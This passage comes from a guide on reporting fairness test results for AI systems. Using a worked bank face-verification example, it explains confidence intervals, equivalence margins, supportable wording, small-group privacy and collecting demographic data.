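| Outside this test | Accepting an impostor, which needs its own test and table |
| People | 9,417 adults, one attempt each, in March 2026 |
| Groups | Sex and ethnicity as people described them |
| Planned comparisons | Seven groups with White men, the best-served group in the earlier test |
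| Margin | 2 percentage points, the most extra rejections that branch staff could put right the same day |
| Correction | Bonferroni, for seven comparisons |
| Planned comparison of versions | Change in the gap between Black women and White men |
| Not assessed | People under 18, and 25 people from groups below the planned minimum of 30 |
| Group unknown | 162 people, 13 errors (8.0%, interval 4.7% to 13.2%) |
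| Exploratory results | By age and type of phone, in an appendix |
| Plan | Registered in February 2026 by an independent tester |

The second table gives the results for the eight groups.

| Group | People | Errors | Error rate (95% interval) | Gap with White men (corrected interval) | Minimum detectable difference | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 2,400 | 96 | 4.0% (3.3 to 4.9) | | | Reference group |
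| White women | 2,500 | 105 | 4.2% (3.5 to 5.1) | 0.2 points (−1.3 to 1.7) | 2.2 points | Equivalent within 2 points |
| Asian men | 1,500 | 57 | 3.8% (2.9 to 4.9) | −0.2 points (−1.9 to 1.6) | 2.7 points | Equivalent within 2 points |
| Asian women | 1,500 | 75 | 5.0% (4.0 to 6.2) | 1.0 points (−0.8 to 3.0) | 2.7 points | Inconclusive |
| Black men | 600 | 33 | 5.5% (3.9 to 7.6) | 1.5 points (−0.9 to 4.7) | 4.2 points | Inconclusive |
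| Black women | 600 | 66 | 11.0% (8.7 to 13.8) | 7.0 points (3.8 to 11.0) | 4.2 points | Difference found |
| Women of mixed ethnicity | 90 | 6 | 6.7% (3.1 to 13.8) | 2.7 points (−1.8 to 13.5) | About 15 points | Inconclusive |
| Men of mixed ethnicity | 40 | 0 | 0% (0 to 8.8) | −4.0 points (−5.2 to 11.3) | About 26 points | Inconclusive |

The intervals for the rates use Wilson's method, and those for the gaps use Newcombe's. The Bonferroni correction raises the confidence level of each gap's interval from 95% to 99.3%, and the testers use that interval to check for both a difference and equivalence.

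The test gives the least information about men of mixed ethnicity, but they have the lowest error rate, so a reader who didn't see the last three columns might conclude that the software works best for them. Even the sample of 1,500 Asian women was too small to show either that a gap exists or that any gap is within the margin, because their interval includes zero and extends past the margin.

To compare versions, the report needs only a few more numbers. On the same people, version 3.1 made errors on 96 Black women (16.0%) and 108 White men (4.5%). Version 4.2 fixed 42 of those errors on Black women and introduced 12 new ones. It fixed 30 on White men and introduced 18. The gap fell from 11.5 percentage points to 7.0, a reduction of 4.5 points (95% interval 2.1 to 6.9).

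The bank could summarize all this in four sentences: "Version 4.2 wrongly rejected 11.0% of Black women and 4.0% of White men. The gap is 7.0 points, which is 4.5 points smaller than in version 3.1 (interval 2.1 to 6.9). Error rates for White women and Asian men were within 2 points of the rate for White men. Results for the other four groups were inconclusive."

A report should state the threshold because a gap can depend on it. In their chest X-ray case study, Sutariya and Petersen found a significant gap between racial groups in how often the model wrongly labeled sick patients as healthy, but no significant gap in how well it ranked patients from healthy to sick. The curves of detections against false alarms were similar for Black and white patients, but a shared threshold put the two groups at different points on those curves. Without the threshold, readers of a report on that model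 couldn't tell whether the model was poor or the threshold was badly chosen.

The report should also define the comparison group exactly. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox compares women under 25 with people who are neither women nor under 25. This keeps the number of tests low, but it leaves out older women and younger men.

The line for exploratory results separates them from the planned comparisons. Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory because conclusive ones are so hard to design.

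Developers of language models usually publish their tests in a system card, a document released with the model. The card should state the exact model version, the instructions the model received, the temperature setting, the number of runs per question and how often the answers change between identical runs. It should also state the number of questions about each group. If a model gives a stereotyped answer 1.2% of the time, the 95% interval is 0.4% to 3.5% for 250 questions and 1.1% to 1.3% for 25,000. The second interval would be wider if the developer had created the 25,000 questions by inserting different names into a few hundred templates.

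### Wording that the evidence supports

Developers can avoid most overclaiming by choosing from a short list of phrases and checking that their evidence supports the one they choose.

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Not assessed | None, but the report names the group and gives the reason |
| Inconclusive | An interval for the gap that includes zero and extends beyond the margin, with the minimum detectable difference |
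| Difference found | A corrected interval that excludes zero, in a comparison planned before the test |
| Equivalent within a stated margin | An interval that lies entirely inside a margin set before the test |
| Gap reduced by *x*, interval *y* to *z* | An interval for the change that excludes zero, both groups' old and new error rates, and the remaining gap |

A developer who set no margin can never use the fourth phrase, so if the interval includes zero, the result is inconclusive, however small the gap looks. If a gap differs from zero but is within the margin, the report should give both findings, for example "a difference of 1 point, within our margin of 2 points".

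The last phrase requires the developer to give both groups' error rates, so that readers can see whether levelling down narrowed the gap. If the group was singled out because its error rate was high in the first test, the developer also needs to use new people in the second, as in the bank's test. Otherwise, regression to the mean will account for part of the reduction. If the interval for the change runs from −3 to 11 points, the developer should call the result inconclusive.

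Under these rules, the Metropolitan Police would describe its results for false alerts at the default threshold as "inconclusive" instead of claiming consistent performance across demographic groups. Instead of "by up to 20 times", Microsoft could have reported that the gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men fell by 19.3 points (interval 14 to 25) on one set of photographs, with 1.5 points remaining.

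A report should not claim "bias eliminated". A finite test can show that a gap is small but not that it is zero, because the confidence interval always has some width. If two groups both have a true error rate of 4%, a test needs about 830,000 people per group to have a 90% chance of showing that their rates are within 0.1 percentage points of each other. Showing that they are within 0.01 points takes about 83 million per group, which is more people than most groups contain.

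Even a test that large would cover only one kind of error, one version, one threshold and the groups on the list. The bank's report contains no results on impostors. Even if version 4.2 had shown no gap in wrongful rejections, it might still have let impostors open accounts in Black women's names more often than in White men's.

A developer that has found and fixed a fault can announce this by describing the fix. For example, "We replaced a camera setting that underexposed dark skin" is a claim about a cause, which engineers can verify directly. The developer overclaims only if it treats removing one cause of the gap as eliminating the gap.

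### Privacy in small groups

A full table can reveal individual results. In DCWP's second example, software scores applicants for "culture fit", and three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median. If the fourth man knows his own score, he can tell that the other three all did better. If the table had shown 0% for the group, anyone who knew that one of these men had applied would know that he had not scored above the median.

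The 2% option does not prevent this, because the report must still give the number of applicants and the scoring rate for any group it leaves out of the ratios.

Deleting a group's row doesn't hide its results either if the totals still include them. If the bank removed the row for the 40 men of mixed ethnicity but printed totals of 9,230 people and 438 errors, anyone could subtract the other rows and recover the missing one. The bank would have to hide a second row or drop the totals. Yearly reports create the same problem if a group grows from four people to five, because the difference between the two tables is one person's result.

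Statistical agencies sometimes add random noise to published counts. The noise barely affects the figures for large groups but makes the figures for small ones unreliable. If it changed the error count by two, a typical amount, the rate would move by 0.08 percentage points for the 2,500 White women and by 5 points for the 40 men.

The risk depends on who could recognize the people in the table. Hardly anyone knows who volunteered for the bank's test, so publishing figures for a group of 40 is unlikely to harm them. Applicants to a small company are much easier to identify. There, a sensible compromise is to keep the group's row in the public table, replace its figures with "too few to publish", and give the full table to the regulator or an independent auditor. Readers then still know that the developer has little evidence about the group.

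### Asking people for sensitive information

Reporting error rates by ethnicity requires knowing people's ethnicity, which many people would rather not give to an employer or the police. ISO/IEC advises against having software guess it from photographs, because the same flaw in a photograph can affect both the guess and the face recognition result. If a lens distorts the width of a face, for instance, the software may assign the person to the wrong group and also fail to recognize them, which creates a false link between group and error.

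It is usually better to recruit volunteers for the test, ask them directly about their demographics, and have an outside tester hold the answers. The developer then needs only each group's results, and the system's ordinary users don't have to disclose anything. But volunteers may differ from those users, so the report has to describe how the tester recruited them.

Some volunteers will still decline to answer. DCWP requires employers to publish the number of people in unknown categories, and its first example has 250, nearly 9% of everyone the software assessed. That is almost 15 times the number of Native American women in the table, so if even a few of the 250 belong to that group, its result could change completely. The rule doesn't require results for people in unknown categories, but it should. Alderman and colleagues recommend checking whether a dataset's limitations differ for people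 recorded as "unknown" or "prefer not to say". In the bank's test, the software rejected 8.0% of the people who gave no group, compared with 4.7% of those who did. The difference is not conclusive, but it gives the bank a reason to find out who the people who gave no group were.

### Keeping readers

A report with 30 caveats may mislead as badly as one with none, because people stop reading and remember the headline. A report should therefore express its caveats as numbers and put them where readers will look. For example, it can give a minimum detectable difference of 26 points beside a group's name. That is shorter and much harder to ignore than "Small samples may limit the reliability of these findings", which readers learn to skip because it could appear in any report.

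The bank's report has a four-sentence summary for customers and journalists, two tables for anyone deciding whether to buy the software, and an appendix for statisticians who want to check the analysis. The summary has to mention the worst-served group and the number of inconclusive results, since most people will read nothing else.

A small developer that can't afford to test 9,417 people doesn't have to test that many. If it can recruit only 300, it can use all of them for the one comparison where it has most reason to expect harm, and list the other groups as not assessed.
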